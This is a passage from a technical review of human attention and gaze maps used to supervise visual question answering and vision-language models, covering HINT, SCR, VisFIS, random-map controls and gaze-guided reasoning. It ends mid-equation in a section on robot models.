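| VQA-HAT | Mouse | 0.612 | 0.339 |
| SALICON | Mouse, no question | 0.634 | 0.479 |

Eye movements agree better with other eye movements than with mouse maps, even when the recordings come from a different laboratory. The lean towards the centre does not explain this. Applying the same correction as before leaves agreement of about 0.70 between VQA-MHUG participants. (VQA-HAT correlates less with the centre here than in the original paper, probably because the overlap contains only 410 questions.)

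SALICON's workers moved a mouse over blurred pictures without any question to answer, yet their maps matched the gaze of people answering questions slightly better than the VQA-HAT maps did. The two comparisons use different pictures, so the small gap means little. But if gaze depended mainly on the question, the VQA-HAT maps should have matched it much better than SALICON's.

Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Attention in Reasoning*, measured how much a gaze map depends on the question. For 299 pictures about which people had answered at least two different questions, they correlated the maps for one question with the maps for another. The correlation was 0.709 over the full three seconds of viewing, but it fell from 0.678 in the first second to 0.536 in the second and 0.439 in the third. The tendency to look at the centre also weakened, from a correlation of 0.47 in the first second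 to 0.15 later on. People apparently take in the scene first and then look for what the question is about. A gaze map averaged over the whole viewing mixes the two, so high agreement between viewers is partly due to the picture rather than the question.

Agreement also depends on how researchers process the recordings. Sood and colleagues smoothed the gaze points and reduced the maps to 14 by 14 cells. In *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models*, Christian, Haputhanthri and colleagues (2026) kept 256 by 256 cells and found correlations of only 0.25 to 0.27 between individual viewers. However, their viewers were describing pictures rather than answering questions.

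The most careful comparison of mouse and eye tracking, *Saliency Revisited* (Tavakoli, Ahmed and colleagues, 2017), used the same 700 photographs for both but asked no questions about them. It compared the fixations of 15 viewers with the mouse movements of at least 86 crowd workers. The workers agreed with one another less than the viewers did. The two groups also differed systematically, with viewers looking more at text, faces and whatever people in the picture were looking at, and mouse users focusing more on things one could touch, taste or operate. The maps of eye fixations and mouse movements differed most in the background.

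Even maps pooled from 90 mouse users predicted the fixation maps less well than maps from the 15 viewers did. That comparison favors the viewers' maps, since the fixation maps came from the same 15 people, but the mouse maps also stopped improving noticeably after 40 or 50 users. This would be expected if annotators share errors, because averaging cannot remove shared errors. Using mouse data instead of eye data also affects how models rank. When Tavakoli and colleagues ranked eight saliency models, the rankings by mouse and by eye on the same photographs correlated at 0.73, whereas rankings by eye on two different sets of photographs correlated at 0.95.

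Gaze may still not be the better training target. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2020) object in *AiR* that VQA-HAT may not reflect the attention of people actually doing the task, and they are probably right. But a map that keeps the evidence and leaves out the search for it might be more useful to a model than an accurate record of where someone looked. Both kinds of map have passed similar tests of whether they keep the information needed to answer. When Sood and colleagues masked 300 pictures to show only the parts people had looked at, two new participants answered 62.43% of the questions correctly, against 63.87% for people who had seen the full pictures.

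### Right answers and wrong ones

If marked regions contain the evidence, people who answer correctly should look at them more than people who answer incorrectly. Chen and colleagues built AiR-D, the other eye-tracking dataset in the table above, to check this. Twenty people wearing eye-tracking headsets read each of 1,422 questions, saw the picture for three seconds and then answered. The questions were hard enough that people got 22% of them wrong. The objects that mattered took up no more than 4% of the picture, so random glances would rarely land on them.

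The questions came from a dataset that lists every object in each picture with its attributes and relations, so Chen and colleagues could break a question into steps. Answering "Is there a bag to the left of the girl that is wearing jeans?" requires finding the jeans, then the girl, then the bag. For each step, they rescaled the gaze map to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then averaged its values inside a box around the relevant object to get a score. A score of 2 means the object received attention two standard deviations above the average for the picture.

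People who answered correctly scored higher at every kind of step. The gap was widest for steps that read off an attribute such as a colour (4.17 for correct answers against 2.03 for wrong ones) and narrowest for steps that combine two conditions with "and" (2.26 against 1.54). Looking at the centre of the image does not explain the difference, because the two groups' average gaze maps were almost identical (*r* = 0.997). The difference developed late, as people who went on to answer correctly moved their gaze in the last second to the objects needed for the final steps, while the others' gaze became less accurate.

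Yet people who answered wrongly still looked at some of the relevant places, scoring well above zero at every kind of step. In the 2022 extension, Chen and colleagues measured how well one set of people's gaze maps predicted where another set looked, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.895 among people who were right, 0.864 among people who were wrong and 0.872 between the two groups. The people who were wrong therefore agreed with those who were right about as well as they agreed with each other. Across questions, the correlation between accurate looking and correct answers ranged from 0.05 to 0.33 depending on the step, so where people looked accounted for at most about 11% of the variation in how often they were right.

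The direction of cause is also unclear. A person may answer wrongly because a conspicuous skirt drew their eyes away from the jeans, or may look at the skirt because they misread the question. Either way, when collecting training targets, it helps to record whether each person answered correctly, so that the data can be filtered by correctness. VQA-HAT can't be filtered this way because its workers received the answer in advance.

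### Human-like attention and model accuracy

Das and colleagues noticed that the more accurate of their two networks also had slightly more human-like attention, and suggested that the two might go together. Two networks are weak evidence for this, and the five later ones that Sood and colleagues compared did not support it well. The most accurate, a version of a network called MCAN that processes the picture as a grid, answered 70.24% of questions correctly but had the least human-like attention to the picture, with a correlation of 0.509. Another version of MCAN, which works on detected objects, came second in accuracy at 67.24% and had the most human-like attention, with a correlation of 0.602.

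A comparison across networks can hide a relation within each one, so Sood and colleagues also tested whether each network did better on the questions where its attention was more like people's. For attention to the picture, three of the five networks did, though one of those three results was statistically significant at the usual threshold only in a one-sided test. For attention to the words of the question, all five did. The researchers concluded that making networks read questions more like people do would improve accuracy.

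Human-like attention and correct answers can occur together without either causing the other. An easy question with one obvious key word, for example, may produce both. The two most accurate networks, both versions of MCAN, had text attention that was essentially uncorrelated with human reading. Newer models' attention can follow human gaze closely when the models are given the same task as the viewer. *Emergent Goal-Directed Attention in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that the attention of Google's Gemma during visual search correlated at 0.63 with the fixations of people searching. But only an intervention can show whether closer agreement helps, such as training on human attention maps, as HINT and SCR do.

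One reason to expect a loose connection is that attending to the right place isn't enough for a model to answer correctly. Chen and colleagues found models that attended to a policeman but failed to recognise him, and models that correctly answered a question about one boy's glasses while attending to other boys who also wore none. Location clearly affected one trained model's accuracy, which fell by 7.39 points when they replaced its attention with random weights and rose by 8.00 when they placed its attention on the annotated objects. However, those correct locations came from the list of objects in each picture, not from where people had looked.

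### Why the relevant region is not unique

All of these comparisons treat the human map as the correct answer to where the evidence lies, but Das and colleagues end their paper by doubting that such an answer exists. Suppose the question is "What animal is present in the picture?" and the picture contains a cat. A region is sufficient if a person who sees only that region can answer. The cat is sufficient, and so is any larger region that includes it, up to the whole picture, provided the extra parts don't mislead the person. (Chen and colleagues' distractors show that they sometimes do.) Sufficiency therefore can't identify one region as the correct answer.

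Asking workers for the smallest region sufficient to answer a question does not establish that every part of that region is necessary. Das and colleagues call finding such a region an ill-posed problem in the space of pixels, because one can black out pixels at random and people will probably still recognise a cat. The cat's face might also be enough by itself, and so might its back and tail. These two regions share no pixels, so no single pixel is necessary, even though the question couldn't be answered if the whole cat were hidden. Two workers who each sharpened one of the regions would both have done the task correctly, but their maps would not overlap.

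Some of the disagreement behind the figure of 0.623 may therefore not be error. Averaging the two workers' maps misrepresents this disagreement. It gives half the weight to the face and half to the tail, which suggests that the answer depends partly on each, when either alone would be enough.

Das and colleagues ask what the right "semantic space" would be, with units larger and more meaningful than pixels. Whole objects are the obvious candidate. *Interpretable Visual Question Answering by Visual Grounding from Attention Supervision Mining* (2018) describes another dataset, VQA-X, in which annotators outlined the objects or regions that most prominently justify the answer. AiR-D uses boxes around objects. With objects as units, the worker who chose the cat's face and the worker who chose its tail agree, because both marked the cat.

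Marking objects as evidence still leaves some ambiguity. In the question about the bag, the jeans are necessary only if there are several girls in the picture. The ambiguity is worse when a question asks about something absent. If the answer to "Is there a red bottle on top of the table?" is no, there is no bottle to mark, and the evidence is the whole tabletop, or arguably everywhere a bottle might stand. In such cases, Chen and colleagues marked objects that commonly appear together with the missing one. This convention is workable, but no person pointed to those objects as the reason for answering no.

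If a worker sharpens only a cat's face, an explanation loss may treat the tail as irrelevant, even though the tail would identify a cat in a new picture where the face is hidden. The same can happen with praise that an annotator leaves unmarked in a film review.

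## Training visual question answering models on human attention maps

Researchers trained on VQA-HAT maps despite these ambiguities because the models of the time often answered without using the picture. *Taking a HINT* (Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of "What color are the bananas?", which a model may answer with "yellow" even when the bananas are green. Because the word "banana" is the same in every question but bananas look different in every photograph, a network learns to link "banana" with "yellow" long before it learns to recognise colour.

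To expose this shortcut, Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017), in *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, rearranged existing datasets so that the usual answers changed between training and test. They called the result VQA-CP, for "changing priors", where a prior is how common each answer is for a given type of question. They grouped questions by their opening words and their answer, and put each group entirely into either the training set or the test set. For example, the usual answer to "What sport" questions might be "tennis" in training and "volleyball" in the test.

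Most work on this problem uses UpDn, a model that detects objects in the picture, weights them by relevance to the question and picks an answer from a fixed list. In Selvaraju and colleagues' tests, UpDn scored 62.85% on VQAv2, a standard dataset, and 39.49% on VQA-CPv2, which divides the same material differently between training and testing.

### HINT: matching the order of importance

Selvaraju and colleagues call their method HINT, for Human Importance-aware Network Tuning. It first turns the human map into a score for each detected object *k*:

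$$s_k = \frac{E_{\text{in}}(k)}{E_{\text{in}}(k) + E_{\text{out}}(k)}$$

*E*ᵢₙ is the map's average weight inside the object's box, and *E*ₒᵤₜ is its average weight outside the box. An object with averages of 0.6 inside and 0.2 outside scores 0.75. HINT then computes the model's sensitivity to each object, α, by summing the gradients of the correct answer's score with respect to the numbers that describe the object.

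Human scores lie between 0 and 1 and gradients can have any size, so HINT compares only their order. It finds every pair of objects that the model ranks the opposite way from people and adds up the gaps:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{(r',r)\in S} |\alpha_{r'} - \alpha_r| + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}$$

*S* is the set of misordered pairs, and the last term is the usual loss for wrong answers, with λ set to 10. If the human map ranks the bananas above the produce stand, but the model's sensitivities are 0.1 to the bananas and 0.4 to the stand, that pair adds 0.3 to the loss. The pair adds nothing once the order is right.

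With maps for about 6% of the data, HINT raised accuracy on VQA-CPv2 from 39.49% to 46.73% and on VQAv2 slightly, to 63.38%. Training the model's attention weights to follow the same human ranking left VQA-CPv2 accuracy at 39.37%. Selvaraju and colleagues attribute this failure to the model's later layers, which need not use what the attention selects. When they hid objects one at a time, the change in the answer's score correlated at 0.48 with the gradients but only 0.10 with the attention weights.

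"Taking a HINT" concluded that HINT made the model right for the right reasons. On test pictures, the correlation between the model's gradients and the human maps rose from −0.09 to 0.18, which is still weak.

### SCR: criticising the wrong answers

A model can also rely on the right object for the wrong answer. Wu and Mooney (2019), in *Self-Critical Reasoning for Robust Visual Question Answering*, asked UpDn what a man was eating. It focused on his banana and answered "hot dog", which was the more common answer in training. Their method, SCR, starts from a list of six objects that probably includes the important one. One penalty applies when any object off the list influences the correct answer more than *v*\*, the most influential object on it. The other deals with up to five wrong answers that the model prefers to the correct one:

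$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{crit}} = \sum_{a} w(a)\,\big(S(a,v^*) - S(a_{\text{correct}},v^*)\big)$$

*S* is the sensitivity of an answer to an object, so training reduces the banana's influence on "hot dog" relative to its influence on "banana". The weight *w* is small for answers that mean nearly the same as the correct one, such as "cattle" for "cow".

Wu and Mooney made the list of objects in three ways. SCR scored 49.17% on VQA-CPv2 with VQA-HAT maps, 49.45% with the nouns from the written explanations in VQA-X, and 48.47% with only the nouns in the question and answer, which required no extra human work. UpDn alone scored 39.7%. The human maps therefore accounted for 0.7 points of a gain of about 9.5 points, even though the lists made from the question and answer contained only 54.3% of the objects on the lists made from the maps.

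Wu and Mooney presented this as an advantage because their method could work without human explanations. They attributed the gain to a drop in false sensitivity, their term for cases where the model gives a wrong answer that depends more on the key object than the right answer does. This happened on 35.5% of test questions before training and 20.4% after training with the human maps. But it also fell to 22.6% with the nouns alone, an early sign that the content of the human marks might matter little.

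### Inverted and random maps

Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, tested this by training UpDn further with HINT on the attention maps and with SCR on the VQA-X explanations, then repeating the training with control annotations. They made inverted annotations by replacing each importance score *s* with 1 − *s*, and random annotations by drawing scores between 0 and 1. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over five runs.

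| Further training | VQA-CPv2 training set | VQA-CPv2 test | Test, yes/no questions | Test, "other" questions | VQAv2 validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (UpDn) | 84.0 | 40.1 | 41.1 | 47.2 | 64.4 |
| HINT, human | 73.9 | 48.2 | 65.2 | 47.5 | 61.3 |
| HINT, inverted | 71.2 | 48.0 | 67.2 | 47.1 | 60.3 |
| HINT, random | 72.0 | 48.1 | 66.9 | 46.9 | 59.5 |
| SCR, human | 75.9 | 49.1 | 70.3 | 48.0 | 61.3 |
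| SCR, inverted | 75.7 | 49.2 | 73.4 | 46.4 | 59.1 |
| SCR, random | 70.0 | 49.1 | 74.7 | 45.1 | 61.4 |
| Penalty without marks | 78.0 | 48.9 | 69.8 | 47.8 | 62.6 |

On the test as a whole, the human maps raised accuracy by 8.1 points, 0.1 more than the random ones did. HINT also reached 48.1% when Shrestha and colleagues drew new random scores on every pass through the data, so the improvement didn't depend on highlighting the same objects each time.

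They compared the versions using Welch's *t*-test, which checks whether two averages differ by more than chance would explain. Every version differed clearly from the baseline. When versions of the same method were compared with each other, no *p*-value was below 0.3, well above the usual threshold of 0.05. The differences were also tiny, which matters because a non-significant result doesn't prove that two methods are equal. The HINT model trained on human maps and the ones trained on control maps got the same questions right or wrong about 90% of the time.

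The last row of the table comes from a loss that uses no marks of any kind:

$$\mathcal{L} = \text{BCE}(P, y) + \lambda\,\text{BCE}(P, 0)$$

BCE is binary cross-entropy, a standard classification loss, *P* is the model's scores for all possible answers and *y* is the correct scores. The second term pushes every score towards zero, including the score of the correct answer. Shrestha and colleagues trained with this loss on a random 1% of the questions and got 48.9%. (If training ran until the loss was as low as possible, it should shrink all the scores by the same factor and leave their order alone. The benefit presumably comes from disturbing the model for a limited time, and they report the result after eight passes.)

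All the methods lowered accuracy on the training set by 6 to 14 points. They also lowered accuracy on VQAv2, where the usual answers are the same in training and testing. Selvaraju and colleagues had found a small gain on VQAv2 when they trained on all of it, including questions without maps. Shrestha and colleagues also found small gains when they did this, but losses when they trained only on the questions with maps, as they had done for VQA-CPv2.

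They then checked what the correct answers depended on, counting an answer as properly grounded if the object that most influenced it was among the three most relevant according to the human marks. Only 29.76% of HINT's correct answers and 19.78% of SCR's met this criterion, even after training on human marks. Picking one of 36 detected objects at random would succeed about 8% of the time.

### Why the test favoured forgetting

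In the VQA-CPv2 training set, "no" is a more common answer than "yes", and in the test set "yes" is more common. UpDn learned to answer "no", and its 41.1% on the yes/no questions is below the 50% expected from random guessing. Suppose "no" is right 80% of the time in training and 20% of the time in the test. A model that always answers "no" scores 20% on the test. A model that has lost everything it learned in training and guesses at random scores 50%, which is 30 points higher, even though neither model uses the images.

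The results in the table fit this explanation. HINT with human maps gained 24 points on yes/no questions but only 0.3 on "other" questions, whose answers are neither yes, no nor a number. Counting questions probably depend most on finding the right objects, but on these HINT gained less than two points and SCR lost half a point.

*On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (2020), by Teney, Kafle and colleagues, including all three researchers from the random-map experiment, tested a program that ignored the image. The program read only the opening words of a question and drew an answer at random, favouring answers that had been rare in training. It got 83.25% of the yes/no questions right, more than any published method the paper listed. VQA-CP also had no official validation set, so most researchers had chosen their settings by looking at test scores. That would favour any setting that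 weakened the priors by the right amount, whatever the marks contained.

### What the control experiment leaves open

The experiment shows that the reported gains on VQA-CPv2 didn't require human marks, though the marks may still have contained useful information. HINT's gradients correlated at 0.102 with human importance scores after training on human maps, compared with 0.051 after training on fixed random maps and 0.011 for the baseline. The versions of HINT and SCR trained on human marks also had the highest shares of properly grounded answers. For SCR, however, training on inverted marks produced a higher correlation than training on human marks (0.058 compared with 0.034).

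Some accuracy figures also suggest a benefit from human marks. On "other" questions, where guessing hardly helps, SCR scored 2.9 points higher with human marks than with random ones, and HINT scored 0.6 points higher. On VQAv2, HINT lost 3.1 points with human marks and 4.9 with random ones. These differences may mean that sensible marks do less damage than random ones. But Shrestha and colleagues reported no significance tests, and the penalty that uses no marks did about as well on "other" questions as either method with human marks.

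A test on which random guessing can add tens of points is also poorly suited to detecting a benefit of one or two points. Further training on the questions with human maps might also help on its own. Teney and colleagues noticed that the answers to those questions are distributed more like the test answers than the other training answers are. This can't be the whole explanation, because the penalty worked on a random 1% of questions.

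### VisFIS: four ways to use a mark

Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022), in *VisFIS*, accepted the result and looked for a training method that would need real marks. Their method adds four objectives to the usual loss. The model should give the correct answer when it receives only the important objects (sufficiency), and spread its confidence evenly over all answers when it receives only the unimportant ones (uncertainty). It should be almost insensitive to unimportant objects (invariance), much as in Ross and colleagues' penalty. Its gradients should point in the same direction as the marks (alignment).

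They tested it on three datasets, of which only VQA-HAT has human attention maps. CLEVR-XAI has computer-generated scenes with exact masks of the relevant objects, and GQA has photographs with lists of the objects each question refers to. For each dataset they made an out-of-distribution test set by changing which answers were common, and for VQA-HAT they scored only the "other" questions. They also trained a model to answer from random subsets of objects, to see how much training on incomplete images would help without marking which objects are relevant. The table gives out-of-distribution accuracy in per cent.

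| Method | CLEVR-XAI | GQA | VQA-HAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| UpDn | 36.80 | 31.80 | 28.76 |
| Random subsets, no marks | 39.08 | 31.65 | 29.34 |
| HINT's objective | 37.96 | 31.99 | 27.38 |
| SCR's objective | 37.31 | 31.61 | 28.26 |
| VisFIS | 43.78 | 34.88 | 31.21 |
| VisFIS, random marks | 33.28 | 29.93 | 27.51 |

VisFIS beat the best method without marks on all three datasets, and with random marks it did worse than plain UpDn. This is much better evidence than the original results for HINT and SCR. But the random control probably makes the marks look more useful than they are, because under these objectives random marks teach the model to be unsure when it sees the objects that contain the answer. Methods that use no marks are a fairer baseline, and the gain over them is 1.9 points with the human maps and 4.7 with the exact masks. VQA-HAT had by far the smallest training set, so noisy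 marks may not be the only reason for the gap.

Shuffling the human maps would be a stricter control because it preserves their bias towards the centre. Researchers did this with gaze recordings in 2026.

Ying and colleagues also examined whether models with more plausible explanations, meaning ones that look more human, are more often right. Across models trained on CLEVR-XAI, the correlation between average plausibility and accuracy was only 0.14 ± 0.19. They then sorted four million individual predictions by how faithful the explanation was, using tests that keep or remove the objects it identifies as important. Among the most faithful explanations, the chance of a correct answer rose from about 12.5% when the explanation was least like the reference marks to about 90% when it was most like them. Among unfaithful explanations, plausibility made essentially no difference.

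This helps explain how HINT could produce more human-looking gradients without better answers. However, it is a correlation, and the reference marks were exact masks of the objects that determine the answer, so "plausible" here means close to those objects. The correlation could be weaker with human maps wherever they miss those objects. VisFIS's explanations were less plausible than plain UpDn's on CLEVR-XAI (22.67 against 28.82, where 100 is perfect rank agreement), although VisFIS was much more accurate.

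### Marks that point at missing objects

Poor object detection may also have made the marks less useful for training. UpDn receives a list of objects from a detector, and Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, found that detectors often miss or misidentify the relevant object. Only 30% of their GQA training questions came with all the relevant visual information. If the detector has labelled a cow as a horse, an explanation loss trains the model to base the answer "cow" on an object described as a horse. Researchers had also matched marks to objects by position alone, which gave an average of 5.4 relevant objects per question, although only 2.6 of them also had the right content.

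To correct this, Reich and Schultz described each object by its name, attributes and position, and added or corrected the relevant objects during training. They also identified the test questions for which the detector had found everything needed to answer them. The table gives UpDn's accuracy on those questions in the out-of-distribution test.

| Training method | Usual object descriptions | Corrected descriptions and marks |
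|---|---|---|
| No marks | 55.92 | 62.54 |
| Attention alignment | 55.25 | 66.17 |
| HINT | 54.83 | 64.17 |
| SCR | 56.13 | 64.34 |
| VisFIS | 57.60 | 68.84 |

Under the usual conditions, only VisFIS raised the score by more than a point. With corrected data, all four methods helped, including the attention alignment that Selvaraju and colleagues had found useless. There was no random control, but the accuracy of the marks clearly mattered. VisFIS scored 66.40% when the corrected objects kept their position-based marks. The benefit also depended on the model. With LXMERT, a stronger network, VisFIS raised the score by 2.8 points, while HINT lowered it by 2.2.

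These marks came from GQA's lists of objects, though. When Reich and Schultz applied the same corrections to VQA-HAT, they found no consistent benefit. VisFIS more than doubled the share of well-grounded questions, from 8.37% to 18.73%, but accuracy rose only from 28.56% to 28.62%. The earlier gain from VisFIS also did not reappear under the usual conditions, where it scored 24.13% on the full out-of-distribution test, against 24.38% without marks. Single runs differed from their averages by two points or more, so the experiments could easily have missed a small effect.

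The human maps did not necessarily cause this result. The image annotations available for VQA-HAT cover only 80 kinds of object, compared with 1,702 for GQA, so Reich and Schultz could correct much less. They also had to guess from a heat map which objects the worker had meant. VQA-HAT's questions often require common sense, and it is less clear which objects a model needs to answer them.

### A test that requires the picture

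If models can answer test questions without using the relevant objects, better use of those objects may not raise their scores. Reich and Schultz measured how often this happens in *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA* (2024). Their measure, introduced in *Measuring Faithful and Plausible Visual Grounding in VQA* (Reich, Putze and Schultz, 2023), compares a model's behaviour when it receives only the relevant objects with its behaviour when it receives only the irrelevant ones. On VQA-CPv2, the UpDn model answered about 36% of the questions correctly with poor grounding and another 14% with good grounding. Three other out-of-distribution tests had the same problem.

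However, the relevant objects for VQA-CPv2 came from the VQA-HAT maps, and the measure's designers had not examined how ambiguous marks affect it. If a worker sharpened only a cat's face and the model used the cat's tail, the measure may count the model as poorly grounded.

Reich and Schultz then built a test, GQA-AUG, that is hard to pass without using the relevant object. They take a question whose answer is an object, such as a cat, and change the object's description to that of a dog or a bird, so the same question has a different correct answer. UpDn's accuracy fell from 40.09% with the original descriptions to 16.27% with the altered ones, and it answered fewer than 4% of the altered cases correctly with poor grounding. Training on corrected object descriptions raised its accuracy to 64.36%, without an explanation loss or any human maps. A test like this could show whether training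 on human maps makes a model use the picture, but Reich and Schultz didn't use it for that.

### Newer models

Current vision-language models process the image directly instead of relying on a short list of detected objects, but results from training them to attend to particular regions are still mixed. *Direct Visual Grounding by Directing Attention of Visual Tokens* (2025) reports that supervising attention to the relevant parts of an image raised accuracy. In *QCAP-VQA* (2026), which covers questions about medical images, supervision raised the share of attention on the structure named in the question from 9.23% to as much as 14.59%, but accuracy stayed within 0.8 points of that of the model trained without it.

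Jojic, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Don't Just Look, Intervene*, propose replacing human judgments of relevance with the image regions that affect a model's answer. They removed one object at a time by repainting the image, and selected the objects whose removal made two large models less confident in the correct answer. They then trained a smaller model, Qwen3-VL 8B, to attend to these regions, and compared this with training it on boxes that three other models had drawn. On held-out questions from the same dataset, training on the regions found by repainting raised accuracy by 3.47 points compared with training on answers alone. Two sets of boxes lowered accuracy by 1.49 and 1.31 points, and the third raised it by 0.69.

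The four sources rank in the same order by their overlap with regions that Jojic and colleagues marked by hand. The two harmful sets of boxes overlapped with the human regions by 0.20 and 0.38, the third set by 0.63 and the repainted regions by 0.74. This suggests that regions people would choose are good training targets, but Jojic and colleagues did not train a model on the human regions. The comparison also covers only 50 questions, all from cases where the repainting method had succeeded. The regions that repainting selects can differ from those people would choose. On counting questions, repainting sometimes selects the empty background, because painting new objects there changes the count.

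## Eye tracking as supervision for vision-language models and robots

Sarch, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Grounded Reasoning from Human Gaze*, trained vision-language models using recorded eye movements, with shuffled gaze as a control. They tracked the gaze of 58 people over 7,109 trials: 2,652 counting questions, 2,312 questions about charts and 2,145 visual searches, such as working out which way a person in a yellow and blue shirt is facing. Participants could zoom in on the spot they were looking at and leave markers there to keep track of what they had already counted.

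Current vision-language models write out their reasoning before they answer, so Sarch and colleagues used the gaze to shape that reasoning. They gave a large model, Qwen3.5-122B, the picture, the question and the coordinates of the fixations, but not the correct answer. The model wrote a chain of reasoning in which each step cites a point in the picture. They generated 25 chains per trial and discarded those with wrong answers, contradictions or heavy repetition. They trained a smaller model, Qwen3-VL 8B, to produce the remaining chains from the picture and the question alone.

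They compared six kinds of training text:

- **No gaze:** the large model received no fixations.
- **Every fixation:** it had to write a reasoning step for each fixation.
- **Shuffled gaze:** it had to do the same with fixations from a different trial.
- **Selected fixations:** it chose which fixations to use but could cite no other points.
- **Flexible guide:** it treated the fixations as hints, could ignore them or add points of its own, and had instructions to trust the picture if the two disagreed.
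- **Raw gaze:** the text was simply the list of coordinates, interleaved with what the participant had said aloud.

The table gives average accuracy in per cent on six public tests, two for each kind of task, and similarity to human gaze in bits per fixation. The last row comes from an additional experiment.

| Training text | Accuracy, supervised training | Similarity | Accuracy, after reinforcement learning | Similarity |
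|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 55.5 | 0.46 | – | – |
| No gaze | 64.2 | 0.71 | 68.8 | 0.99 |
| Every fixation | 55.9 | 1.04 | 65.3 | 1.03 |
| Shuffled gaze, every fixation | 55.8 | 0.01 | – | – |
| Selected fixations | 62.8 | 0.82 | 67.3 | 0.99 |
| Flexible guide | 65.3 | 0.84 | 68.8 | 1.15 |
| Raw gaze | 50.2 | 0.96 | 63.3 | 1.02 |
| Shuffled gaze, flexible guide | 63.4 | 0.68 | – | – |

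When the large model had to describe every fixation, its accuracy was the same whether or not the gaze belonged to the picture, much as random maps had worked as well as human ones in 2020. Using real gaze as a flexible guide raised accuracy by only 1.1 points over no gaze. The gap between real and shuffled gaze was larger, at 1.9 points, because the misleading gaze lowered accuracy somewhat. The reported margins of error, about 0.2 points, cover repeated testing of a model but not repeated training, so the 1.1-point gain may not recur if the model is retrained.

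The gain disappeared after reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts questions and training reinforces the attempts that reach the correct answer. Sarch and colleagues used about 117,000 questions without gaze data in this stage, compared with 6,411 gaze trials in the supervised stage. The model that started from the flexible guide and the one that started without gaze both finished at 68.8%. The flexible-guide model was 0.6 points better at visual search and 0.7 points worse at counting.

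### More human-like, and better at pointing

The similarity measure uses the points a model cites in its reasoning. Sarch and colleagues put a blurred spot on each point, add a faint even layer over the whole picture, and calculate how much weight the resulting map gives to the places where a person looked:

$$q(x) = (1-\epsilon)\,\frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=1}^{M}\mathcal{N}(x;\,p_k,\sigma^2 I) + \epsilon u, \qquad A = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log_2\frac{q(h_j)}{u}$$

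Here *p* stands for the model's *M* points, *h* for the person's *N* fixations and *u* for the density of an even map. The spot width, σ, and the even layer's share, ε, come from separate trials. A score of 0 means the points predict gaze no better than an even map, and each additional bit doubles the density where people looked. The 1.15 bits for the flexible guide therefore correspond to 2.2 times the even density, and the 0.99 bits for no gaze to 2.0 times. The difference is statistically clear but modest.

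The human reference is 1.97 bits, or 3.9 times the even density. Sarch and colleagues describe it as how well the main clusters among a person's odd-numbered fixations predict that person's even-numbered ones within a single viewing. Two different people would probably agree less, so a human ceiling based on agreement between people would likely be lower than 1.97 bits.

The model trained without gaze data became more human-like during reinforcement learning, rising from 0.71 to 0.99, although the reward did not involve gaze. Learning to answer correctly apparently moved its points towards the places where people look. This is some evidence that people look in useful places, but it also means that a model can learn much about where to look without gaze data.

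Gaze also made the cited points more accurate. Another model, GPT-6.1-Sol, checked one randomly chosen point from each answer to 1,500 questions. After reinforcement learning, the claim was correct and the point was on or near its target in 74.9% of cases with the flexible guide and 70.5% without gaze. Two people who checked 100 outputs agreed with GPT-6.1-Sol's combined verdicts 86% and 84% of the time, and with each other 90% of the time.

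Points in the right places would help a reader check a chart-reading answer, even if the model's answers are correct no more often. But the model writes these points as part of its text, so even well-placed ones may not reflect how it reached its answer. Sarch and colleagues show examples in which the model's internal attention falls on the points it cites, but their measure doesn't cover internal attention.

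### Why copying every fixation hurts

Sarch and colleagues argue that much of the information in fixations isn't useful to a model. A person may look at an object to identify it, to rule it out or to check an earlier conclusion. People also look again because that is easier than remembering, whereas a model has the whole picture available throughout. The order of fixations is also unstable. When the researchers compared the two halves of a single viewing, the order in which the person looked at places matched only weakly, at 0.19 on a scale from −1 to 1, presumably because people kept going back to places they had already seen.

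The model's behaviour partly supports this explanation. After training on every fixation and then reinforcement learning, it went back over earlier observations far more often than the original model, and often became confused or got stuck in loops. After supervised training, the damage was greatest in counting. Accuracy on CountQA, a difficult counting test, was 22.8% with every fixation and 41.8% with the flexible guide, compared with 88.4% and 90.8% on ChartQA, a chart-reading test. Someone counting a crowd may look at the same face several times, and a separate reasoning step for each look makes double counting more likely.

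However, shuffled fixations were just as harmful. The large model may write poor reasoning whenever it has to explain every point on a long list, regardless of where the list came from. It also wrote the every-fixation and selected-fixation texts in three stages but the no-gaze and flexible-guide texts in one, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of using gaze. A useful control would have the large model choose an equally long list of points itself and then explain each one.

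### Rewarding a model for using a marked region

*Saliency-R1* (Gong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) rewards the model when its attributions fall in the right place, instead of training it on text that cites the right places. The method calculates how much each part of the picture contributed to the answer through the written reasoning, and rewards the share that falls inside a box around the relevant region. If 30% of the total is inside the box, the model receives 0.3, plus 1 for a correct answer and 1 for the correct format. The model writes eight answers to each question, and training favours those with the highest total reward.

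Gong and colleagues took 8,080 questions with boxes from Visual-CoT, a collection assembled from 12 earlier datasets of documents, charts and photographs. They call the boxes human-annotated, but they did not ask anyone to mark evidence for this experiment. The experiment also does not measure how much people would agree on the boxes.

The most influential point in the picture fell inside the box for 24.5% of test questions before training and 38.6% after it. With rewards for only the answer and format, the figure was 32.6%, so the box reward accounts for about six points. Adding the box reward also raised average accuracy on nine tests by 1.5 points. A model trained with only the box reward, and none for correct answers, came within 0.6 points of the full method.

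The attributions could have become more plausible without any change in what the model relied on, so Gong and colleagues tested this by adding noise to the picture. They report that noise inside the boxes lowered the trained model's accuracy more than the original model's, which suggests that training made it rely more on those regions. They report no training run with random or shuffled boxes, so some of the 1.5 points might come from rewarding the model for concentrating on any compact area.

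### Large gains in robots, and the controls behind them

The largest reported gains from gaze data are in robotics. A vision-language-action model receives camera images and an instruction, such as "pick up the black bowl on the stove," and produces movements. It learns from demonstrations in which a person controls the robot.

Pani and Yang (2026), in *Gaze-Regularized Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation*, added an explanation loss to this training:

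$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{action}} + \lambda\sum_j G_j \log\frac{G_j}{S_j}$$

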